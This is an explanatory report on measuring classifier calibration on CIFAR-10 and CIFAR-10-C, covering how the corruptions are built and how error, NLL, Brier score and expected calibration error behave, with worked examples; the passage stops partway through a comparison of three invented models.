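# Calibration under corruption shift: error, negative log-likelihood and expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C

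## CIFAR-10-C and the models tested on it

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck", and gives a probability to every class on the list. It is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the labels it gives with probability 0.8 should be correct. Researchers usually check this on test pictures from the same source as the training pictures. Pictures in ordinary use are often noisier, blurrier, foggier or more heavily compressed, which can make a classifier less accurate and less well calibrated.

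CIFAR-10-C is a public set of deliberately corrupted test images. Papers that use it mostly report some combination of three scores. Error is the share of images the model misclassifies, negative log-likelihood (NLL) penalises a model for giving the true class a low probability, and expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted probability and accuracy.

### From an image to a confidence

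Nearly all the classifiers in this literature are neural networks. The network takes the pixel values, passes them through a series of layers, and ends with one real number per class. These numbers are the logits. They can be negative, and they need not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: if z_k is the logit for class k, then

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

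where the sum runs over all the classes. Every p_k is positive and together they sum to one. Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, use the standard definitions of the next two quantities: the predicted class is the one with the largest p_k, and the confidence is that largest value.

If a network gives the classes cat, dog and frog logits of 3, 1 and 0, softmax converts them to probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network predicts cat with confidence 0.84. Doubling the logits to 6, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 0.98. Two networks can therefore make exactly the same mistakes with very different confidence, because error depends only on which logit is largest, while confidence depends on the differences between logits. Softmax also doesn't guarantee that predictions made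 with confidence 0.84 are right 84% of the time, so this has to be checked on labelled images.

### The clean images

*The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, which Krizhevsky, Nair and Hinton collected from a larger set called 80 million tiny images. The ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks belong to neither automobile nor truck. The training set has 50,000 images. The test set has 10,000, exactly 1,000 per class, so random guessing gives 90% error. In this report, "clean" data means unaltered test images from the same source as the training images.

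CIFAR-10 images are 32×32 pixels, which is small by current standards, so training on them takes little compute and experimenting with them is easy. Their size also matters for corruption, because they have little detail to lose.

### Building ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a fixed test for ordinary image damage, so that researchers could not pick the corruptions that suited their own method. The test has 15 types of corruption in four families, each with five levels of severity. Hendrycks and Dietterich applied all 75 combinations to the CIFAR-10 test images to make CIFAR-10-C, and to the validation images of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, to make ImageNet-C. They also made one extra type per family for tuning a method before the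 real test.

| Family | The 15 main types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturate |

Most corruption types imitate a physical cause. Gaussian noise can appear in poor light, shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete units, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Where possible, the algorithm varies the corruption between images even at the same severity, so that each image gets its own fog pattern, for example. The severities range from "negligible to pulverizing", in the paper's words.

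Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 main corruption types, because training on a corruption makes a network look more robust than it is. They cite earlier work in which training on one kind of blur did not generalize to other kinds. They allow ordinary data augmentation such as cropping and mirroring. They also distinguish corruption robustness, which is average performance on corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier, from adversarial robustness, which is worst-case performance when an attacker looks for the smallest change that fools a particular classifier.

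Recomputing the corruptions instead of using the stored images can change the results. According to the project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, researchers should use the stored images so that everyone tests on identical pictures. The stored ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image in the "Gaussian noise" folder also has slight JPEG artifacts.

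### Ten thousand photographs, many times over

According to the download page, *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), the first 10,000 images in each corruption file are the CIFAR-10 test set at severity 1, and the last 10,000 are the same test set at severity 5. One label file applies to all the image files.

The 15 main corruption types at five severities make 750,000 images, but from only 10,000 different photographs. For a model with 20% error, the standard error of that figure would be about 0.4 percentage points on 10,000 independent images and about 0.05 on 750,000. The real uncertainty for CIFAR-10-C lies between the two, and it is close to 0.4 if the model tends to fail on the same photographs whatever the corruption. A gap of 0.1 points between two models is therefore weaker evidence than the number of images suggests. The corruption types raise a similar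 problem, because 15 hand-picked types are a small sample of all the ways images can be degraded.

Reusing the test images also isolates the effect of corruption. The clean and corrupted sets contain the same photographs with the same labels in the same proportions, so the corruption causes any drop in a model's score between them. With two separate photo collections, a drop could also occur because one has harder pictures.

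### Fifteen, sixteen or nineteen types

Studies report CIFAR-10-C results over different sets of corruptions and summarize them in different ways. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which made calibration under corruption a standard topic, used 16 corruption types at five severities and reported the quartiles of each score over the 80 combinations. Some of its plots are for Gaussian blur, one of the four extra types in CIFAR-10-C beyond the 15 main ones. The robustness table in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) averages over 15 types and all five severities. A study that included all four extra types would average over 19.

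These choices affect the reported results. If a model has an average error of 25% on the 15 main corruption types and 10% on the four extra ones, its average over all 19 is 21.8%, about three points lower than on the main types alone. A few corruptions with very poor results can raise a mean while barely changing the median. If a model gets worse as severity increases, its average over all severities is well below its figure for severity 5 alone.

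Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich also report a mean corruption error (mCE) in the original paper. They sum a model's error over the five severities of each corruption, divide by the same sum for AlexNet (an early deep network), and average the 15 ratios. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7% on ImageNet-C, which means that its errors are on average about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it misclassifies 76.7% of corrupted images. A single average can also hide differences between corruptions. The README warns that some methods help on certain corruptions and hurt on others, and tells readers to check all 15.

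The safest comparisons of CIFAR-10-C scores are between models in the same paper. A difference between scores from separate papers means little unless both papers use the same corruption types, severities and kind of average.

### Other ways the data can change

Corruption shift changes the input images but not their correct labels. It is usually treated as covariate shift, which Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) define in *LAION-C* as a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), with no change in the probability of each label given the input, P(Y|X). For CIFAR-10-C this is an approximation. A photograph of a cat at severity 5 keeps the label "cat" from the clean test set, even if the noise has left nothing recognisable in the picture. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) apply the term to CIFAR-10-C in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, but state that they do not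 test whether P(Y|X) stays fixed. Where a corruption has destroyed the information needed to identify the object, no classifier can reach zero error, and the right response is low confidence.

Natural shift occurs without an algorithm altering the images, as when they come from a new camera, a different hospital or another region of the world. Salvador and colleagues give ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch as examples, and treat shifts between whole domains, such as from synthetic to real images, as a separate category. A method that works on one kind of shift may fail on another. They cite Nado and colleagues, who found that recomputing some of a network's internal statistics on the shifted test images raised accuracy on ImageNet-C but lowered it on ImageNet-V2. Results on CIFAR-10-C are therefore direct evidence about synthetic corruption of familiar photographs, but only indirect evidence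 about natural shifts such as a new hospital.

Ovadia and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images of unknown classes, using SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. None of the ten CIFAR-10 labels is correct for a house number, so error, NLL and ECE, which require a true class, do not apply. The paper instead reports whether the networks' confidence drops on these images.

### Two families of models

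Most of the results come from two kinds of network, which differ in design and also in how much data they have seen.

Residual networks (ResNets) are convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Each block of layers adds its output to its own input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. In CIFAR-10 studies, they usually start from random weights and train only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer ResNet for 200 epochs (passes through the training data), with random flips and crops of the images. The scores of this small 2019 network are mainly of historical interest, but residual networks are still commonly tested, including in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026).

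Vision transformers, or ViTs, cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector, and process the sequence of vectors with attention layers, in which every patch can draw on information from every other. Allingham, Wenzel and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse MoEs meet Efficient Ensembles*, describe patches of 32×32, 16×16 or 14×14 pixels. A model's name gives its size and patch, so ViT-L/16 is a large transformer with 16-pixel patches. (A 32-pixel patch would cover a whole CIFAR-10 image, so the usual practice is to enlarge the images first.)

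These models are first pre-trained on a very large collection of other images. Allingham and colleagues use JFT-300M, a Google collection of about 300 million images. The models are then fine-tuned, which means that training continues from the pre-trained weights on the smaller target dataset, here CIFAR-10. Some of the ViTs in later sections also send each patch to a few specialised sub-networks, and some results for both families come from ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks.

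CIFAR-10-C is probably less of a shift for a pre-trained ViT than for a ResNet trained from scratch, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. A ResNet trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images has had no fog or JPEG damage to learn from, except what the original photographs happened to contain. Li and colleagues point out that large collections scraped from the web already contain plenty of blur, noise and compression. In LAION, a public web-scale collection, they found images that look much like the ImageNet-C corruptions. On a standard measure of distance between image sets, LAION was closer to ImageNet-C (about 40) than to a new set of deliberately strange distortions (about 70). They conclude that a model trained on such a collection may do well on ImageNet-C only because it has trained on similar damage. Their evidence concerns LAION and ImageNet-C, but the same doubt seems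 reasonable for JFT-300M and CIFAR-10-C.

### Does a good clean score carry over?

CIFAR-10-C is needed for choosing between models only if clean scores don't predict corrupted ones. For error on ImageNet-C, the first results were mixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that networks with lower clean error generally had lower corrupted error too, and that most of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet came from better accuracy overall, with little change in how much their error rose under corruption. But DenseNet-121 had a higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) and a lower mean corruption error, or mCE (73.4% against 76.7%), so choosing between the two by clean error would have picked the less robust network.

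Ovadia and colleagues concluded early on that better accuracy and calibration on clean test data did not usually lead to better calibration on shifted data. More recently, Nakai and colleagues trained many small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether quantities computed before any test on shifted data could rank the networks by how much accuracy they would lose. Quantities that predicted the gap between training and clean test accuracy did not reliably predict the gap on CIFAR-10-C. A network that was inaccurate to begin with can have a small gap, so the size of the gap is not quite what a practitioner would want to know.

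The simpler question is whether a model that beats another on the clean CIFAR-10 test images also beats it on the corrupted ones, and whether the answer depends on using error, NLL or ECE as the score.

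## What error, negative log-likelihood and expected calibration error measure

Error, NLL and ECE are all computed from a model's probabilities for each test image and the image's correct label. Error depends only on whether the class with the largest probability is the correct one, and NLL depends only on the probability of the correct class. ECE depends on the confidence, which is the largest probability, and on whether the prediction is right.

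### Ten predictions scored by hand

The table gives made-up probabilities for ten pictures, each of a cat, a dog or a frog. The last two columns show each picture's contribution to NLL and to the Brier score, a fourth measure that many calibration papers report.

| Picture | cat | dog | frog | True class | Prediction | −ln p(true) | Brier term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | cat | right | 0.020 | 0.001 |
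| 2 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | dog | right | 0.051 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 | frog | right | 0.083 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | dog | wrong | 2.526 | 1.657 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | cat | right | 0.163 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | dog | right | 0.288 | 0.105 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 | cat | wrong | 1.386 | 1.055 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.65 | frog | right | 0.431 | 0.185 |
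| 9 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | cat | right | 0.598 | 0.365 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | cat | wrong | 1.050 | 0.665 |

Error is the share of wrong predictions, here 3/10 or 30%.

NLL is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class:

NLL = −(1/n) Σ_i ln p_i(y_i),

where n is the number of images and y_i is the true class of image i. The NLL column adds up to 6.60, so the NLL is 0.66. Raising e to the power −0.66 gives 0.52, which is the (geometric) average probability the model gives to the true class. A perfect model has an NLL of 0. On CIFAR-10, a model that gives all ten classes probability 0.1 has an NLL of ln 10, or about 2.30. Neural networks usually train by minimizing the same quantity, under the name cross-entropy loss.

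The three wrong predictions account for 75% of the total, and picture 4 alone for 38%. Suppose the model had given "dog" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.08 for picture 4, and added the difference to "frog". The prediction would still be "cat" with confidence 0.90, so error and ECE would not change, but NLL would double to 1.33. Ovadia and colleagues say the drawback of NLL is that it can put too much weight on very small probabilities.

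The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

Brier = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_k (p_i(k) − [k = y_i])²,

where the bracket is 1 if k is the true class and 0 otherwise. For picture 4 this is 0.90² + 0.92² + 0.02² = 1.657. The average over the ten pictures is 0.41. A single picture can never contribute more than 2, so the change to picture 4 that doubles NLL raises the Brier score only to 0.42. Ovadia and colleagues also divide by the number of classes, which would make this score 0.14. On CIFAR-10 that convention makes the Brier score ten times smaller for the same predictions, so it is worth checking before comparing papers.

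### Bins and the reliability diagram

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, its predictions with confidence p are right with probability p. Nobody can check this one value at a time, because hardly any two images get exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround is to group predictions of similar confidence into bins and compare averages:

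ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|.

Here B_m is the set of images in bin m, |B_m| is the number of them, acc is the share of them the model gets right, and conf is their average confidence. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width. With five such bins, the ten predictions fall into the top three:

| Confidence | Pictures | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of pictures × gap |
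|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 9, 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 6, 7, 8 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 1 to 5 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.07, which some papers write as 7%. The largest single gap, 0.12, is the maximum calibration error, which Guo and colleagues suggest for high-risk uses.

A reliability diagram plots the same table, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Each bin gets a bar as tall as its accuracy. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the bars reach the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The model is overconfident in bins whose bars stop below the diagonal and underconfident in bins whose bars rise above it. For the ten pictures, the bar around 0.5 would touch the diagonal, the next would fall slightly short, and the bar around 0.9 would fall clearly short. The diagram does not show how many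 predictions are in each bin, so a reader cannot work out the ECE from it. Guo and colleagues therefore print a histogram of confidence above the diagram. Their best-known example, from 2017, compares two networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The bars of a small five-layer network follow the diagonal closely. A 110-layer ResNet is more accurate, but its average confidence is well above its accuracy.

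*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes ECE as the calibration measure that papers commonly report.

### Which scores reward honest probabilities

A scoring rule assigns a number to one set of stated probabilities and one outcome. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, under which a rule is proper if stating the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other probabilities do equally well.

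Suppose a picture is so blurred that 70% of the pictures that look like it show cats and 30% show dogs. If a model gives "cat" the probability p, its expected NLL is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is lowest at p = 0.7, where it is 0.61, compared with 0.76 at p = 0.9 and 0.69 at p = 0.5. The expected Brier score, 1.4(1 − p)² + 0.6p², has slope 4(p − 0.7), so it is also lowest at p = 0.7. Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that only the true probabilities minimize their expected value, for any number of classes and any true probabilities. Error is proper but not strictly proper, because every p above 0.5 leads to the prediction "cat" and an expected error of 30%, whether p is 0.7 or 0.99.

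ECE is not a proper scoring rule. It is defined only for a group of predictions, and a model can reach the best value without using the images. Ovadia and colleagues point out that a model can do this by always reporting how common each class is. The ten CIFAR-10 classes are equally common, so such a model gives each of them probability 0.1 for every picture. Its confidence and accuracy are both 0.1, whichever class it picks, so its ECE is 0, but its error is 90%, its NLL is 2.30 and its Brier score is 0.90. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, make the same point with a set of images that is half dogs and half cats, where answering 0.5 every time is calibrated but useless.

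A less extreme version keeps the model's predictions. In the table above, the model is right on 70% of the pictures. If it kept its ten predicted classes but gave each of them confidence 0.70, and 0.15 to each of the other two classes, its ECE would fall from 0.07 to 0 and its error would stay at 30%. Its NLL would rise from 0.66 to 0.82, because its confidence would no longer be higher on the easy pictures than on the hard ones. This is why *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) plots the sharpness of a model's predictions together with their calibration. Without sharpness in the plot, two of the recalibration methods it tested were much harder to compare.

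A proper score is the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. Ovadia and colleagues say that ECE is not the calibration term of any proper score, and Berta and colleagues prove that no single proper score has a calibration term based on absolute gaps, as ECE is. To get a calibration error of that kind, they have to use a different proper score for each stated probability.

### What the error rate implies about the other two scores

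When a prediction is wrong, the model has given at least as much probability to the class it chose as to the true class. The two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so the true class got at most 1/2. Each wrong prediction therefore adds at least −ln(1/2) = ln 2, or about 0.69, to the sum in the NLL formula. Right predictions add something positive or nothing. Dividing by the number of images gives NLL ≥ error × ln 2, or

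error ≤ NLL / ln 2.

A model with an NLL of 0.05 therefore has an error of at most 7.2%, and a model with 1% error has an NLL of at least 0.007. The limit is often loose. For the ten pictures it is 95%, while the actual error is 30%. The limit is exact only if the model is certain whenever it is right and splits its probability evenly between two classes whenever it is wrong. A similar argument gives error ≤ 2 × Brier score.

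A very low NLL guarantees a low error, but a model with low error can still have a high NLL. One wrong prediction can raise NLL by any amount, as picture 4 showed, and with ten classes, even a correct prediction has an NLL of about 2.3 if its confidence is barely above 0.1.

For ECE there is a limit in the other direction, but only for overconfident models. If average confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every bin, each absolute value in the formula is just confidence minus accuracy. The weighted sum over the bins then collapses to

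ECE = mean confidence − accuracy.

Mean confidence cannot exceed 1, so ECE is at most 1 − accuracy, which is the error. The ten pictures meet the condition, and subtracting their accuracy of 0.70 from their mean confidence of 0.77 gives the 0.07 found above.

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate. Some pre-trained models have an error of around 1% on clean CIFAR-10, so such a model's ECE is at most about 0.01 if it is overconfident in every bin, however poorly its confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. On corrupted images where the same model has 25% error, its ECE can be as high as 0.25. A low clean ECE from a very accurate model is therefore weak evidence that its confidence is reliable. This limit does not apply to underconfident models. A model with 1% error and an average confidence of 0.90 has an ECE of at least 0.09, because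 ECE is never smaller than the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy.

Chance also accounts for some of what remains. If a model misclassifies 1% of images in the long run, its accuracy on 10,000 test images has a standard error of √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.001. Many reported differences in clean ECE are no larger than that. Comparing two models on the same images is somewhat more precise because they tend to fail on the same difficult photographs, but a gap of 0.001 is still weak evidence of a real difference.

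In *A Benchmark Study on Calibration*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that among CIFAR-10 networks with accuracy above 90%, the more accurate ones had lower ECE. The pattern disappeared when they included less accurate networks. This fits the ceiling, but they did not test whether the ceiling explains it.

### How the bins change the figure

The same predictions on the ten pictures have an ECE of 0.07 with five equal-width bins and 0.24 with ten. Five bins with two pictures each give 0.16, and a separate bin for every picture gives 0.34. With ten equal-width bins, raising the confidence on picture 7 from 0.700 to just 0.701 moves it into the next bin and raises the ECE from 0.24 to 0.26. Ten pictures are far too few for a real measurement, but the two causes of the spread, cancellation within bins and chance, also affect the ECE with 10,000.

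ECE is too low when overconfident and underconfident predictions fall in the same bin, because their errors cancel in the averages. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with 450 predictions at confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 at confidence 0.58, all right. Together they have an average confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.55, so if one bin covers 0.5 to 0.6, the ECE is 0.003. With a bin boundary at 0.55, it would be 0.465.

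Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the calibration error of a binned model is never higher than that of the original, and that for any choice of bins there are cases where the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested for this underestimation on ImageNet with VGG16, an older convolutional network. They recalibrated it on 20,000 images, used 5,000 to choose bins with equal numbers of images, and measured calibration on another 25,000. With 15 bins the measured calibration error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar.

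Random variation in bin accuracy makes ECE too high. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy in each bin will differ a little from its long-run value, and the absolute value in the formula counts a difference in either direction as a positive gap. For a bin with n_m images and confidence p, the expected gap is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n_m). Using more bins leaves fewer images in each, which makes the expected gap larger.

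A perfectly calibrated model with 1% error on 10,000 images and a confidence close to 0.99 on all of them still gets a nonzero ECE by chance. With 15 equal-mass bins, which each hold the same number of images (about 667 here), this ECE is about 0.003. With 15 equal-width bins, all the images fall in the top bin, and the ECE is about 0.0008. The difference between the two is larger than the 0.001 standard error above. Real networks lie somewhere in between. Nixon and colleagues note that most of the networks' confidences are close to 1, so with equal-width bins one or two bins usually determine nearly all of the ECE.

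Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured how far estimates of calibration error are from the true value. They took the outputs of ten networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and fitted smooth curves to each network's distribution of confidence and to the relation between its confidence and accuracy. These curves let them calculate the true calibration error and simulate any number of test sets. Binned ECE was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. In one set of simulations, it was still up to 2 percentage points too high with 5,000 images. Equal-mass bins had less bias than equal-width bins throughout. Roelofs and colleagues squared the gaps between confidence and accuracy, which gives large gaps more weight, so their percentages are not directly comparable with ordinary ECE.

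They also tested how many images it takes to detect miscalibration. Detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 images, and with fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected. The simulated model spread its confidence evenly between 0 and 1, which real CIFAR-10 networks do not do, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, accurate models often have calibration errors below 2% on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

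### Proposed replacements

The simplest fix is to subtract the part due to chance from each bin's squared gap. On average, this part equals the variance of the bin's measured accuracy. Kumar and colleagues take this correction from weather forecasting and estimate the variance from the data as acc(1 − acc)/(n_m − 1). They prove that, with B bins, the correction makes the number of images needed for a good estimate grow with √B rather than B. In an experiment with VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates were closer to the reference value, especially with few images or many bins.

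Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins by a rule instead. In a sensible model, higher confidence should go with higher accuracy, so they add equal-mass bins until one more would stop accuracy from rising from each bin to the next. On their ten networks, they used each measure to choose among three recalibration methods. Standard ECE led to the best method, as judged by the fitted curves, for three networks, and their rule did so for seven. The debiased estimate was better for perfectly calibrated models and their rule for more realistic ones.

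Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, avoid bins because binned ECE can jump when a prediction changes slightly, as it did for picture 7. They instead average over neighbouring predictions with a bell-shaped weighting and compute the calibration error from the smoothed values. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), the method sets the width of the weighting equal to the resulting calibration error and finds that value by repeated halving, so the user doesn't have to choose it. The jumps may matter less in practice than in theory. Chidambaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, compared binned ECE with their own continuous measure on pre-trained image classifiers and found that the two followed each other closely.

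In V-ECE, the newest of these methods, Berta and colleagues train a small correction model on four fifths of the test predictions to predict the true label from the classifier's probabilities. They then measure how much the corrected probabilities improve the score on the remaining fifth, and repeat this for each fifth. If no correction improves the score, the classifier is calibrated. An imperfect correction achieves only part of the possible improvement, so on average the estimate is at or below the true calibration error. The method can also measure overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

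Berta and colleagues compared 17 estimators of calibration error on two-class problems. They drew new labels from a known model fitted to real classifiers' outputs, so they could calculate the true calibration error. Most estimators that used the same data for fitting and measuring overestimated it in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the versions of V-ECE. But ordinary ECE with 15 equal-mass bins was about as accurate as the default V-ECE, and estimators that reused the data ranked models better. Top-label calibration is also a two-class problem, since a prediction is either right or wrong. However, the classifiers used tabular data rather than images, so the results may not carry over to CIFAR-10.

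According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no estimator can reliably recover the squared-gap version of ECE from a finite sample without some assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence. *h-calibration* (2025) reports several versions of ECE, using equal-width bins, equal-mass bins, the correction for chance, and the rule of Roelofs and colleagues.

Gopal (2021), in *Why Calibration Error Is Wrong Given Model Uncertainty*, objects to using calibration error for a model that averages over several possible explanations of the data, such as an ensemble. Suppose measurements scatter around a fixed but unknown mean, and a model assigns the highest probability to means around 0. It then gives each measurement a 50% chance of being below 0. If the true mean is 0.5, only about 31% of the measurements will be below 0, however many are taken. The model looks miscalibrated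 even though its distribution over the mean was reasonable, because every measurement shares the same unknown mean. Gopal would instead ask whether the observed accuracy or calibration was plausible under the model. This is a fair test of the model's probabilities as a whole, but someone who has to act on a stated probability of 50% is still worse off if the event happens 31% of the time.

### The top class or all ten

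ECE, as Guo and colleagues define it, measures calibration only for the predicted class. On CIFAR-10 it leaves out the other nine probabilities, although they can matter in use. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that reports a 50% chance of a benign tumour, a 10% chance of an aggressive cancer and a 40% chance of something else. The patient needs the 10% to be accurate as well as the 50%.

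Two common forms of calibration include the other classes. Class-wise calibration requires each class's probability to match how often that class is the true one. Full calibration, also known as canonical calibration, requires the entire list of probabilities to match how often each class is the true one among images given that list. Full calibration is the stronger condition, but *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) explains that it is harder to estimate, because it requires grouping images by ten numbers instead of one.

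Nixon and colleagues propose two class-wise measures. Static calibration error computes a binned error for each class separately, over all images, and averages the results. Adaptive calibration error does the same with equal-mass bins. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) reports that a widely used implementation of static calibration error doesn't match Nixon and colleagues' definition.

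The choice of calibration measure can change which recalibration method looks better. Nixon and colleagues recalibrated a CIFAR-10 network with histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data, and with a version that does this separately for each class. The ordinary version had the lower standard ECE (0.007 against 0.013), but the per-class version had the lower ECE when ECE was computed separately for each class (0.019 against 0.021). In a larger test, they ranked eight recalibration methods on CIFAR-10 with 32 calibration measures. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one fitted number, ranked first under standard ECE but fourth under static calibration error. Per-class histogram binning ranked sixth under standard ECE and first under static calibration error. They recommend measuring calibration separately for each class,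 with equal-mass bins and squared gaps.

Tao and colleagues reached a more favourable view of ECE. They evaluated 117,702 trained networks from NATS-Bench, a public collection of small convolutional networks with systematically varied designs, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a reduced ImageNet, and added 11 vision transformers. ECE ranked the networks much as most other measures did, including NLL and the Brier score, but the class-wise measures disagreed. On the reduced ImageNet, the class-wise measure with equal-mass bins tended to give the opposite order from the others, which led them to doubt it. This problem was smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

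Agreement between measures does not show that they are correct, because they could share the same bias, and Tao and colleagues had no true calibration error to compare them with. Nixon and colleagues ranked recalibrated versions of one network, all already fairly well calibrated, whereas Tao and colleagues ranked thousands of networks that varied widely. It seems plausible that the choice of measure matters much more when models differ slightly than when they differ a lot.

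Another result from Tao and colleagues supports this. Before temperature scaling, the number of bins changed ECE only modestly. Afterwards, when the remaining calibration errors were small, ECE doubled with 100 bins and was five times as high with 500, and the rankings with 100 and with 500 bins were almost entirely different. Tao and colleagues recommend testing recalibrated models with several numbers of bins.

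### One ECE per corruption or one for all

On CIFAR-10-C, a study can compute a score for each corruption at each severity and average the results, or it can pool all the images and compute the score once. Both methods give the same error, NLL and Brier score, because each is an average over images and every corrupted set has 10,000 images. ECE can differ greatly between the two methods.

Suppose a model has confidence 0.8 on every image in two corrupted sets of equal size. Its accuracy is 0.7 on the foggy images, so it is overconfident by 0.10, and 0.9 on the brightened images, so it is underconfident by 0.10. Each set has an ECE of 0.10, so their average ECE is also 0.10. When the sets are pooled, the accuracy is 0.8, which matches the confidence, so the ECE is 0.

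With the same fixed bins and sets of equal size, the pooled ECE is never higher than the average of the separate ECEs. In each bin, pooling adds up the gaps from all the sets before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative gaps can cancel, while averaging takes the absolute value of each set's gap first. The two figures are equal if all the sets err in the same direction within each bin, even if the direction differs between bins. For example, errors on foggy and brightened images can be opposite without canceling if the foggy images have confidence around 0.9 and the brightened ones around 0.6. Averaging also keeps more of the upward bias due to chance, since each separate ECE comes from only 10,000 images.

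The pooled ECE is more useful for describing an even mixture of all the corruptions when it isn't known which one affected each image, while the average ECE is more useful for describing a typical single condition, such as a camera that spends the whole day in fog. Ovadia and colleagues took their quartiles over separate ECEs, so overconfident predictions on one corruption could not cancel underconfident predictions on another.

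The choice between pooled and average ECE can also change which model looks better. If a second model is overconfident by 0.05 on both the foggy and the brightened images, the model above has the lower pooled ECE (0 against 0.05), but the second has the lower average ECE (0.05 against 0.10).

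## Why the three measures can rank models differently

Error, NLL and ECE can rank the same models differently even when two studies use the same bins and combine the corruptions in the same way. Three invented models for a ten-class problem such as CIFAR-10 illustrate this. Each model gives its predicted class some confidence and splits the remaining probability evenly among the other nine classes. When a model is wrong, each of those nine is equally likely to be the true class.

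Model A is right on 90% of images and always has confidence 0.90. Model B is right on 92% and always has confidence 0.99. Model C has confidence 0.99 on 80% of the images and 0.54 on the other 20%. Its accuracy equals its confidence in both groups, so its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 90%.

| Model | Error | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0 | 0.545 | 0.189 |
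| B | 8% | 0.07 | 0.553 | 0.158 |
| C | 10% | 0 | 0.403 | 0.153 |

A's NLL is −0.9 ln 0.90 − 0.1 ln(0.10/9) = 0.545, of which 0.095 comes from right predictions and 0.450 from wrong ones. B makes fewer mistakes, but the loss on each is ln 900, or 6.8, compared with ln 90, or 4.5, for A. B's NLL is therefore slightly higher, at 0.553, and 0.544 of it comes from mistakes.

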